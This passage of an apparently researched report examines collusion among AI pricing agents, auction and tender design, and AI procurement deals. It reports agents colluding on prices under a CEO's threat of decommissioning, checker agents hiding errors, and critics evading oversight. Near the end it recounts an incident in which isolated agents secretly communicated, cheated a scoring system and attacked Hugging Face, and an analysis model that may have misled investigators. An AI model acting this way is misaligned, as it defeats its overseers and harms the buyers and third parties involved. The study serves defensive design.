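| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
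| Two patient agents on models of different size | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning seller that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The result for unequal data fits the theory. If a seller's rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ, collusion requires

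δ ≥ (D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − P)],

where C, D and P are again the profits from colluding, from undercutting and during the punishment. When two sellers split a profit of 90 and a price war leaves them nothing, the threshold is 0.50 if ρ is 1 and 0.67 if ρ is 0.5. In one run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept charging $1.60. The other tried $1.65, got no response and settled at $1.55.

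Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't help buyers. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, while the smaller one tried different prices before following the larger one's. They took more than twice as long to settle as two models of the same size but reached almost the same price.

Keppo and colleagues understate the overcharge for three, four and five sellers because they measure it against the competitive price for two. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, three agents overcharged by 46 per cent, four by 23 per cent and five by 15 per cent. The three agents' price of $2.00 is also exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened coordination, but prices were still above the competitive level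 after 1,000 periods.

The researchers repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. The overcharge was 36 per cent when one agent was impatient and 42 per cent when one had less data, and even these mismatched pairs charged far more than two identical DeepSeek agents.

The better model was not necessarily better at colluding, because its average price of $2.31 was well above the monopoly price of $1.92. Prices that high can harm buyers a great deal while earning the sellers very little extra. By the study's demand formula, the two sellers together earned only about 7 per cent more than they would have by competing, whereas a monopolist would have earned about 50 per cent more.

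### What the agents see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market with harsher competition, where products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer. They tested standard learning algorithms, including several that adjust prices based on past profits, and most ended up close to the competitive price.

Language-model selling agents colluded only in some set-ups. When the agents chose a new price every period after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices, consumers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade. When the agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods, consumers kept 95 per cent.

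The researchers altered one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products to find out which change mattered. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the overcharge, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Asking the agent for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. A buyer that tests a seller's base model would therefore learn little about how the seller's agent will behave, because the same model can compete or collude depending on what its operator shows it.

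These results seem to support keeping prices secret, but secrecy worked less well when the two sellers had different set-ups. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices noticed that it kept making sales when it charged more. It followed the rival's price upwards, staying just below it. The average price was 0.26, compared with nearly 0.36, the maximum, when both agents could see each other's prices. Secrecy lowered the price in this case but didn't make it competitive. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so other runs might have ended differently.

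A seller with different software can also disrupt a high price. One learning algorithm, which could calculate what every possible price would have earned, kept its price slightly below a language model's. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods, and the algorithm earned 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods.

### Messages and divided markets

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five AI sellers trade with five AI buyers and let the sellers message each other. Each seller valued a batch of metal at $80, each buyer valued it at $100, and all of them could change their offers in each of 30 rounds. The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand, so $90 is only the midpoint of that range.

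When sellers could message each other, they planned together more often and asked for higher prices. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, but the sellers' total profit was lower, apparently because they made fewer sales. A message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that didn't keep their margins up had a much larger effect, raising the average price to $96.26.

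Monitoring lowered prices only when the sellers weren't also under threat from the chief executive. When an AI overseer read the sellers' messages, and the sellers had been warned that they could lose their licence for colluding, the average price fell to $86.24. With the chief executive's threat added, it was $96.16, about the same as without monitoring. A purchasing contract that forbids collusion may similarly have little effect on an agent whose operator rewards it only for high margins.

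Agents can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues had two AI firms choose how much to make of two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms soon specialised, and in all ten runs each took almost the whole market for the product it could make at lower cost.

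Buyers weren't necessarily worse off when the AI sellers specialised, even though this looks like a cartel dividing up its customers. Typically, one firm sold about 80 units and the other 5. By the game's demand formula, 85 units sell at a price of 57.50. If each firm had chosen its most profitable quantity without coordinating, they would have made about 73 units in total, and the price would have been higher, at about 63.30. It is also efficient for each firm to make what it can produce more cheaply. A buyer that sees AI sellers specialise should therefore check the price before concluding that they have colluded.

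### Sellers that share a base model

A buyer can also pay too much when each seller's bids look normal on their own. Suppose two sellers each submit a bid that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, both are above x with probability (1 − x)², so the lower bid averages 1/3. If both sellers always submit the same bid, the lower bid averages 1/2. The buyer then pays 50 per cent more on average, although each seller's bids have the same average and spread as before.

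Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that no test of a single seller's bids can detect this kind of collusion, however many bids it examines. A buyer has to compare sellers' bids with one another, as some bid-rigging screens do. The sellers don't need to communicate, or even know that they are using the same model. The collusion doesn't rely on threats of punishment either, so making undercutting more tempting may not help. A seller could gain by bidding differently if it knew how its rival's bids moved, but it would never learn that by simply following its software's advice.

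Xu and colleagues tested whether agents that share a model submit similar bids. They had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, with three different sets of instructions for each model. They then removed the part of each bid that six visible features of the order, such as its size and urgency, could explain. The remaining parts had a correlation of 0.053 between two agents on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models.

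Both figures are tiny. A correlation of 0.053 means that the unexplained part of one agent's bid accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in the unexplained part of the other's. If two bids are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the lower one averages 94.36 when they are independent and 94.51 when their correlation is 0.053. The buyer therefore pays 0.15 more on average, compared with 5.64 more if the bids were always identical.

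The correlation also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It was 0.053 at a temperature of 0.3 and close to zero at 0.6 or above. It varied between developers too, from about −0.05 to 0.17. The experiment shows that a shared model can make bids more alike, but not that the effect is large enough to matter much to a buyer with two bids. It didn't test sellers that also share data or instructions, which might bid much more alike.

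Similar bids are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues examined auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain, where specialist firms bid to have their block of transactions added next. Even apparently honest pairs of bidders bid so similarly that a screen for collusion would need a threshold of at least 0.50 to keep false alarms to 5 per cent, and collecting more data didn't help.

They suggest counting independent decision-makers instead. On one day of these auctions, 23 operators controlled 40 bidding identities. Based on how often each had the highest bid, concentration among the identities was equivalent to having about 15 equal bidders, but among the operators it was equivalent to having only 4. A buyer that already asks bidders about their owners and subcontractors could also ask which model they use to price their bids.

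### Steering orders towards the seller that cuts its price

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied online marketplace rules that send more customers to sellers that cut their prices. An organisation that controls which suppliers its staff can order from could use similar rules.

Suppose a company's 100 branches each order one item per period from either of two sellers, whose cost is 60 per item. Both sellers charge 100, so each supplies 50 branches and earns 2,000. Because many branches order out of habit, a seller that cuts its price to 90 wins only 25 more branches and earns 2,250. In a price war at 70, each seller still earns 500. Collusion is then very easy to sustain, because the threshold discount factor is only (2,250 − 2,000)/(2,250 − 500) = 0.14.

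The company could instead show its branches only the cheaper seller, or both if their prices are equal. A seller that undercuts slightly now wins every order and earns almost 4,000, and the price falls to 60 in the price war. The threshold rises to 0.50, but patient sellers can still collude.

The company can go further by making its rule depend on past prices. The seller listed last period remains the only one listed unless it raises its price or its rival undercuts it by more than 10. Two sellers charging 100 can no longer share the orders, because one of them gets everything. The other has no sales to lose, so it has a strong incentive to undercut. Unequal treatment matters because, if the rule treated sellers with equal prices equally, both would profit from keeping their prices equal.

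To collude now, the sellers would have to take turns being listed, with the listed seller raising its price to let the other replace it. The listed seller could instead keep its place and earn another 4,000. In the price war that followed, it could stay listed at a price of 70 and earn 1,000 per period, because its rival couldn't undercut that price by more than 10 without making a loss.

| Which seller the branches see | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
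|---|---|
| Both | 0.14 |
| The cheaper one, or both if prices are equal | 0.50 |
| Last period's seller, unless it raises its price or its rival beats it by more than 10 | 0.76 |

Very patient sellers could still take turns, but learning algorithms would probably find this difficult, because a seller that hands over the list goes a period without sales. In Johnson and colleagues' theory, steering can benefit consumers considerably even when sellers collude. In their simulations with learning algorithms, however, these benefits sometimes required rules that depended on past prices and treated sellers unequally.

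The rule's advantage for the listed seller keeps the price at 70, while competition under the simpler rule brings it down to 60. A smaller advantage would cost the buyer less but would give sellers less reason to compete to be listed.

A buyer could have an algorithm find a purchasing rule instead of designing one by hand. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) had one algorithm choose which sellers a marketplace would promote. The sellers' algorithms adapted to its rule, and the marketplace's algorithm then revised the rule to make consumers better off. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) applies a related method to two sellers whose costs change and are hidden from the marketplace. The algorithm learns a price ceiling for each pair of prices and displays only the sellers whose prices are at or below it. The marketplace commits to this rule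 before the sellers adapt, for the same reason that a town has to stick to its reserve price.

Hiding sellers also takes away choice. In the demand formula that Keppo and colleagues used, buyers have different tastes, and hiding one of two equally priced sellers harms them as much as a price increase of about 17 cents. If two sellers collude at $1.80, hiding one benefits buyers only if the other's price falls below about $1.63. Hiding a seller does almost no harm to a buyer of standard office paper, but could do a great deal if each supplier's product suits different staff.

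Whoever runs a purchasing rule also needs to want low prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that a monopoly marketplace that takes a commission has a direct incentive to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that the objective of a marketplace's recommendation system strongly affects the prices that sellers' algorithms reach. A company that steers its own orders doesn't have this conflict of interest, although its purchasing officer might.

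### Auctions for learning algorithms

Advice that works against a human bidding ring can fail against algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated repeated auctions in which Q-learning algorithms bid for advertising space. The algorithms drifted into collusion when winners paid their own bid and bidders learned only their own results, but they competed when the winner paid the second-highest bid. These results carry over to sellers in a tender.

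In a first-price tender, a seller does best to bid one step below its rival, whatever the rival bids. If two selling algorithms both happen to bid high after experimenting, each can make a large profit by bidding just below the other, so they learn to stay near the high price. In a second-price tender, where the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, each seller can simply bid its own cost. It has no reason to track its rival's bids, and bidding higher doesn't increase its profit on the work it wins.

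Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when the organiser told bidders what they would have had to bid to win. Suppose two algorithms with a cost of 60 both bid 98 and win equally often, for an average profit of 19. An algorithm that sees only its own results has to try bidding 97 to learn that this earns 37. If the buyer tells it the bid it had to beat, it can work this out without trying. The comparison by Bichler and colleagues supports this finding. Two algorithms that could both calculate what other prices would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while two that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000.

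The language models in the same study, however, charged more when they could see their rivals' prices. Publishing the winning bid may therefore help if the sellers use simple learning algorithms, but hurt if they use language models or if people in a ring want to check up on one another. When bidders are simple algorithms, the buyer can avoid choosing whether to publish by paying the winner the second-lowest bid, but Marshall and Marx showed that human rings can control that format more easily. The buyer therefore needs some idea of whether people, simple algorithms or language models are setting the bids.

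### Bans, fines and suspensions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules with penalties work better than instructions. It used the same kind of market as Lin and colleagues, with two firms and two products. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either both on the same model or each on a different one.

In some runs, the agents read a ban on collusion. In others, a program monitored the firms' quantities and market shares and applied a published schedule of sanctions. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms could get out of a fine by returning to normal behaviour.

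| Rules | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

Each row covers 90 runs. Using two different models did not reliably reduce market division, which agrees with what Keppo and colleagues found for models of different sizes.

If collusion brings a firm an extra 100 per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least 400 to deter it.

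The study measured collusion by how far the firms specialised, not by the prices buyers paid. The fines may therefore have discouraged firms from making what they could produce most cheaply. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for part of that fall. The program suspended firms only 12 times, and suspension would be a poor threat for a real buyer with two suppliers, since suspending one would leave the buyer facing a monopolist.

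The written ban had only a weak effect in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where market division between two GPT-5 Mini firms became slightly worse under it. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents lowered their price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. The two studies used different instructions, markets and measures, so it is hard to say which result would hold elsewhere. A buyer can't write a seller's instructions or easily check them, but it can write penalties into a contract, as long as it can afford to enforce them.

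### How closely do these markets resemble real purchasing?

The experiments most closely resemble markets where sellers post prices online and change them often. Two patient DeepSeek agents took an average of 195 periods to meet the test for stable prices, including 100 periods to confirm that prices had settled. A petrol station that changes its prices 20 times a day would reach 195 periods in about ten days, while a firm that bids in one tender a year would need almost two centuries. Firms could still train their agents on simulated tenders beforehand or give them records of past ones.

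Most of the simulated sellers also make only one decision, while real sellers choose quality, advertising and which contracts to bid for. Coordination on some of these can even help buyers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, found that algorithms could learn to spend less competing for advertisements, which lowered sellers' costs and led to lower prices.

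Another limitation is that most of these studies used small or older models, because thousands of pricing decisions are expensive to run. Bichler and colleagues used newer models and also found high prices, but often in single runs. More capable agents might coordinate better, or they might detect sooner when undercutting is profitable.

The biggest difference for a buyer is that most simulated buyers are only demand formulas. They can't save orders, sponsor a new supplier or threaten to make the product themselves, so the experiments don't test most of the measures that weaken human cartels. In the metal market of Agrawal and colleagues, the buyers could at least hold out for a better offer. When the sellers could send messages but their superiors didn't threaten them, the average price stayed within a dollar of the midpoint.

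## Could people arrange their demand for AI services to keep providers competing?

Unlike the simulated buyers, real buyers of AI services can postpone or combine orders, hold a tender, or run a model themselves. How much this helps depends on who is coordinating. AI firms such as OpenAI and Google might coordinate on prices or contract terms. Rival firms' AI selling agents might coordinate without the firms knowing. AI agents hired to do or check work might coordinate against their principal by putting in less effort, hiding mistakes or ignoring instructions. Economists developed the theory of collusion for sellers that want to win orders, so it applies more directly to AI firms than to hired agents.

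### Who sells the best models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what a model can do. In its spring 2026 figures, at least four companies had a model that scored 155 or more: OpenAI (159), Google (157), Anthropic (156) and Meta (155). Three Chinese developers followed: Moonshot (152), Alibaba (150) and Z.ai (150). The uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide, so the order within each group means little. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the ranking may have changed.

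The basic condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.75 for four sellers to collude and 0.86 for seven. Collusion is therefore harder to sustain if customers see the Chinese models as real alternatives. The sharp fall in prices that the OECD reported suggests that providers have been competing so far.

Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable computers can run those models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

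Open-weight models give buyers an outside option that colluding providers can't withdraw. A large buyer, or one with confidential data, can run such a model on its own computers. A smaller buyer can avoid the fixed cost of doing so by paying a hosting company such as Fireworks or Together.

For example, a closed model might settle 90 per cent of an insurer's 10,000 monthly claims without staff help, and an open-weight model 85 per cent. If each remaining claim costs 8 in staff time, the closed model is worth 4,000 a month more to the insurer than the open-weight one. If a hosting company charges 3,000 a month for the open-weight model, closed providers can charge the insurer at most 7,000 a month, even if they all collude.

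That limit rises if the open-weight model is worse than it appears. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the open-weight model settled only 80 per cent of claims, closed providers could charge the insurer 11,000. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some testers use outside hosting companies that may run the open models less well. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

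Buyers can't be sure that developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models. Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3 model in July 2025, but Epoch AI's table lists Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid service. If developers stopped publishing weights, buyers could keep using the existing open-weight models, but those would fall further behind with every new closed model.

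Providers could also coordinate on what they sell. Idowu and colleagues cite research on France's three mobile operators, which avoided offering cheap plans that would have taken customers from their expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands. Open-weight models might similarly stop AI providers from holding back cheap versions of their own models, but this is an extrapolation from a very different industry.

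### OneGov

The United States government has started to negotiate AI prices centrally. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, launched its OneGov programme in April 2025. According to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, agencies had often paid different prices for identical products, and GSA wanted to act as "one buyer" for all the agencies.

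The first AI deals cost almost nothing. The agreements that replaced them give a percentage discount on usage, which providers measure in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* describes the first of the new agreements, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* describes the second.

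| Provider | Early offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage from October 2026 until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off usage from 27 October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency until 15 November 2026 | GSA had announced nothing by late October |

The early offers resemble the first-year discount that sellers give a customer they expect to lock in. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, a GSA official said prices would "eventually increase". She also said some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts, so the low prices gave buyers some bargaining power while they lasted.

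The new agreements give agencies a shared price but don't combine their orders, because neither agreement requires agencies to buy anything. A provider therefore has little reason to offer a larger discount. Suppose three providers each sell agencies 100 units of usage at a price of 5 per unit. Each unit costs 3 to supply, so each provider earns 200. If one provider cuts its price to 4.50 and agencies gradually move 10 units to it, it earns only 165. If the agencies had promised all 300 units to the cheapest provider, the same price cut would have earned it 450.

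A percentage discount also leaves the provider in control of the list price. If the list price is 10 per million tokens, agencies with a 50 per cent discount pay 5. If the provider raises it to 14, they pay 7 at the same discount. A larger discount isn't always a better deal either. If a model costs 5 per million tokens after its discount and uses 3 million for a task, the task costs 15. A model that costs 9 per million and uses 1.5 million does it for 13.5. Publishing the discounts lets rivals compare them, as the Danish concrete makers could, but OpenAI and Anthropic could have reached similar terms by competing.

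GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.6 billion in savings. That figure depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought and paid, and it doesn't show whether providers are competing harder.

USAi, a less prominent GSA project, may give agencies more bargaining power. It lets them test models from several providers, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*. The hospitals in the antibiotic study got lower prices because they could choose between drugs, and an agency that knows which models can do its work is in a similar position. GSA could go further by letting the provider of any model that passes an agency's tests bid for a year's guaranteed usage. This proposal is extrapolated from the evidence on medicines.

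### What if the providers coordinate for the public's benefit?

Proposals made in September 2026 that AI laboratories should pace their development together are harder to judge. An agreement to improve products more slowly would normally count as collusion, but the proposed one would be meant to protect the public, including people who never buy AI. Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion, and don't claim to have solved it.

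Pacing could unintentionally make price collusion easier by making developers surer of their future profits. Suppose four leading developers have a discount factor of 0.97 per quarter, but each has only a 70 per cent chance of still being a leader in the next quarter. If a developer that falls behind earns nothing, its effective discount factor is 0.97 × 0.7, or 0.68, which is below the 0.75 that four sellers need to sustain collusion. If pacing raised that chance to 90 per cent, the effective discount factor would be 0.87, well above the threshold. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from the basic condition for collusion.

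Buyers can also break a pacing agreement without meaning to. A large government order for the most capable model rewards any laboratory that moves ahead, just as a large order for tetracycline rewarded a low bid. A government that supports pacing could instead give bidders no credit for capability beyond the agreed level and let them compete on price, reliability and service.

Laboratories in a pacing agreement would have to share some information to show that they were complying. They could give test results and release dates to an independent body but keep their prices and customers private. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies had signalled price increases through public announcements. The Commission made them stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. A pacing agreement could include the same rule.

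### A tender for AI agents

The tender below is invented, and its design extrapolates from research on human bidders and simulated markets. A county wants AI agents to process its invoices, and six companies bid. After the bids close, the county draws 1,000 old invoices at random and has each company's agents process them. Each error costs the county 5 to correct, so the county adds the correction cost to each company's price and chooses the lowest total.

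| Company | Base model | Price per 1,000 invoices | Errors in the test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 500 | 40 | 700 |
| B | X | 510 | 39 | 705 |
| C | X | 505 | 41 | 710 |
| D | Y | 450 | 62 | 760 |
| E | Y | 460 | 61 | 765 |
| F | Z, open-weight | 400 | 66 | 730 |

A narrowly beats B and C, but all three use model X. If they also used it to set their bids and those bids rose together, the county would have to rely on F's independent offer of 730, or D's 760 if F had not bid. The county therefore learns more from the price of the best offer on a different base model than from the number of bidders.

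Treating A, B and C as a single bidder assumes the worst case. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents on the same model submitted only slightly similar bids. But they point out that the supplier of a shared model may gain from the similarity even if the bidders don't. The developer of model X could also raise its fee. If all three companies passed on an increase of 50, A's total would be 750 and F would win. The county should therefore ask each company which model it uses to do the work and which to set its price.

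Larger, less frequent orders can also make collusion harder. If the companies have a discount factor of 0.97 per month and the county holds a tender every month, even six companies can collude. If it holds one tender a year, the discount factor between tenders falls to 0.69. Six independent bidders would need 0.83, so their collusion would fail. But if the three base models in effect set the prices, the threshold is only 0.67 and the companies could still collude. An 18-month contract would lower the discount factor to 0.58, below that threshold too. This assumes that the companies don't also meet often in other buyers' tenders.

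A long contract at a fixed price would keep the county paying today's price even as market prices fell. If the trend reported by the OECD continued, prices would halve in about a year. The county could instead ask each company for a schedule of falling prices, which would still let it place a large order.

The county should take sealed bids and not reveal who is bidding. Afterwards it could publish the winner and the total paid, and give the losing bids and test results only to auditors. In laboratory markets, language-model agents usually charged less when they couldn't see their rivals' prices. Drawing the test invoices after the bids close makes the scores hard for a ring to predict, as the engineers' scores were in Japan, but leaves officials less room for favouritism than the Japanese scoring did.

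The county can also set a secret reserve price based on what it would cost to run model Z itself. If that cost is 770, the county can reject any higher offer, provided it can actually run the model.

If the county catches the selling agents colluding, it should penalise the companies that operate them. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly alter a banned "Model A" and bring it back as "Model A.1", and nobody has settled when a changed model counts as a new one.

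Some researchers propose far smaller orders, in which AI agents bid for each request a user makes. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum share of the best possible value that such auctions deliver. In their example, the guaranteed share is about 63 per cent when two agents can usually provide at least 90 per cent of the average best value, 74 per cent with four such agents and 84 per cent with sixteen. They also show that a platform can enter its own model in the auction, which works like a reserve price.

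These guarantees concern the value the auctions create, not the price users pay, and they assume that every agent bids only for its own profit. Bidding for single requests might make collusion easier, since each order is tiny and the next one arrives within seconds. A platform could reduce this risk by auctioning a month's requests at once, but it could then no longer match each request to the most suitable agent.

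### What does a hired agent gain by breaking ranks?

A paving firm breaks with its ring because it can earn more by winning the contract, but an AI agent that checks another agent's work may gain nothing by reporting a mistake. If so, its profit from breaking ranks (D) is no higher than its profit from going along (C). The threshold in the condition for collusion, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), is then at most zero, so the agents can keep colluding however little weight (δ) they give to future profits. Larger orders or more bidders don't change this, because the checking agent doesn't gain from winning the order.

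The company that operates the agent does want it, and a buyer can use that. For example, the county could hire one company's agents to process invoices and another's to check them, and secretly add ten invoices with known errors to each batch. An honest checker that finds 95 per cent of errors would catch at least eight of the ten about 99 per cent of the time. One that ignored half the errors to protect the other agent would catch that many only about 5 per cent of the time. The county could replace a checking company whose agents caught fewer than eight, which gives the company a reason to train its agents to report what they find. This works only if the agents can't recognise the planted errors.

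Another approach is to reward the agent itself for reporting collusion. Idowu and colleagues suggest leniency for the first agent to report, which would avoid any penalty and keep or improve its score. They also propose special whistleblower agents. In research they cite, penalties nearly eliminated collusion between simple pricing algorithms. But the program in that research only had to detect a price above the market average, and dishonesty is harder to measure. It can also be hard to tell which agent caused the coordination, and rewarding reports may encourage false ones. An agent trained with such rewards also may not keep pursuing them once it is working for a customer.

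### Drexler's case for dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems that they don't trust individually. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument with later comments. Drexler's main claim is that designers can choose conditions in which very capable systems are unlikely to collude successfully, and that these conditions often make practical sense anyway.

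| What makes collusion harder | How a buyer could arrange it |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Have several agents propose answers and several others criticise them |
| One defector can ruin it | Stop the work if any critic finds a serious fault |
| Different histories and aims | Use different base models, and judge critics by the faults they find |
| Little communication | Let agents see only the documents they need |
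| Single decisions that others can't observe | Start each task without a memory of earlier ones |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Tell each agent only about its own task |

Most of these conditions have a counterpart in procurement. For example, sealed bids limit what sellers can see, and infrequent tenders make each tender more like a one-off decision. The important difference is that Drexler relies on critics with opposing tasks, any one of which can expose a false answer, rather than on a seller's wish to win an order.

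The argument depends on the critics being independent. If five critics each have a separate 50 per cent chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all five do is about 3 per cent. If they share a model and always behave alike, the chance is 50 per cent. Using models from different developers may not be enough. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between different models' bids, but they cite research in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models were correlated at 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that models resemble each other more on tasks with a right answer. Checking invoices is such a task, so different models may make the same errors, which would leave the buyer as unprotected as if the critics had colluded.

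Other critics of the argument say that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate if all of them would benefit. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others would reason. Copies of one model could do this most easily. Giving systems different tasks doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation, since agents with different aims can still gain from the same deception. *On heterogeneous objectives*, an earlier defence of combining systems with different aims, treats collusion between them as an objection that needs a detailed answer.

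This dispute is mostly about AI systems more capable than any that now exist. Drexler has the stronger case against the claim that such systems would inevitably collude, because a buyer needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion. But a buyer also has to know that its own arrangement will work, and the theory can't establish that.

### Agents that helped one another without pay

An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can coordinate without any market reward. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that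 hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat the scoring system. They shared this aim, but some went beyond self-interest and risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. Wijk and colleagues also describe the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers".

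In the theory of collusion, a seller about to leave the market has the most reason to undercut, because it no longer fears punishment. Here, recruiter agents looked for others that were running out of computing budget and persuaded them to take risks for the group. Some of these recruits believed they had already failed, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Even so, a bidding ring could not normally expect a departing member to take risks for it.

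The incident supports some of Drexler's conditions and casts doubt on others. Having many participants didn't prevent coordination, though about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and the agents could communicate and worked together for days. Wijk and colleagues mention one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but the attack went ahead without it. A buyer therefore has to test whether its agents are really separated, and give an agent that refuses a way to raise the alarm.

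One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped, but the investigators didn't study this. The incident also happened in a security test, not a market, and the agents were trying to cheat a scoring system, not keep a customer's price high. It is evidence that agents can coordinate without being paid, but it is extrapolation to say that hired agents would do the same against an ordinary customer.

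### Scattered, dependent and badly advised buyers

Most buyers of AI services are too small to hold a tender like the county's. A person who pays $20 a month for a subscription has no effect on whether providers can collude. If a million people decide separately, their orders arrive continuously, so no provider can win many at once. They would need an employer, a union or a public body to combine their orders and commit them to the winner. The OpenAI agreement is open to state, local and tribal governments, which together with federal agencies employ about 23 million people, but it doesn't require them to commit their orders.

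Buyers may come to depend on a provider faster than they can organise. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* cites Anthropic as saying that use of its models in federal civilian agencies grew about twenty-fold in a year. Even at a 40 per cent discount, twenty times the usage costs twelve times what the original usage cost at full price. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) cites a report that the US health department intends to buy Anthropic's models without inviting rival bids. The department may have good reasons, but it would not find out what a competitor would have charged.

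Buyers may also use an AI model to write their tender, compare the bids or advise them on whether to switch. If that model comes from the current provider, or shares a base model with a bidder's service, its mistakes may favour that provider or bidder even if nobody intended this. The county could use a model from an unrelated developer to check the advice, but it would still need someone who understood the work well enough to settle disagreements between the two models.

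Even experts find it difficult to establish what AI agents have done. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5 per cent of the agents they were investigating ran on that model. They found that it made errors and often took the agents' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. In six days they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. A county that suspected its own agents would have far less money to investigate.
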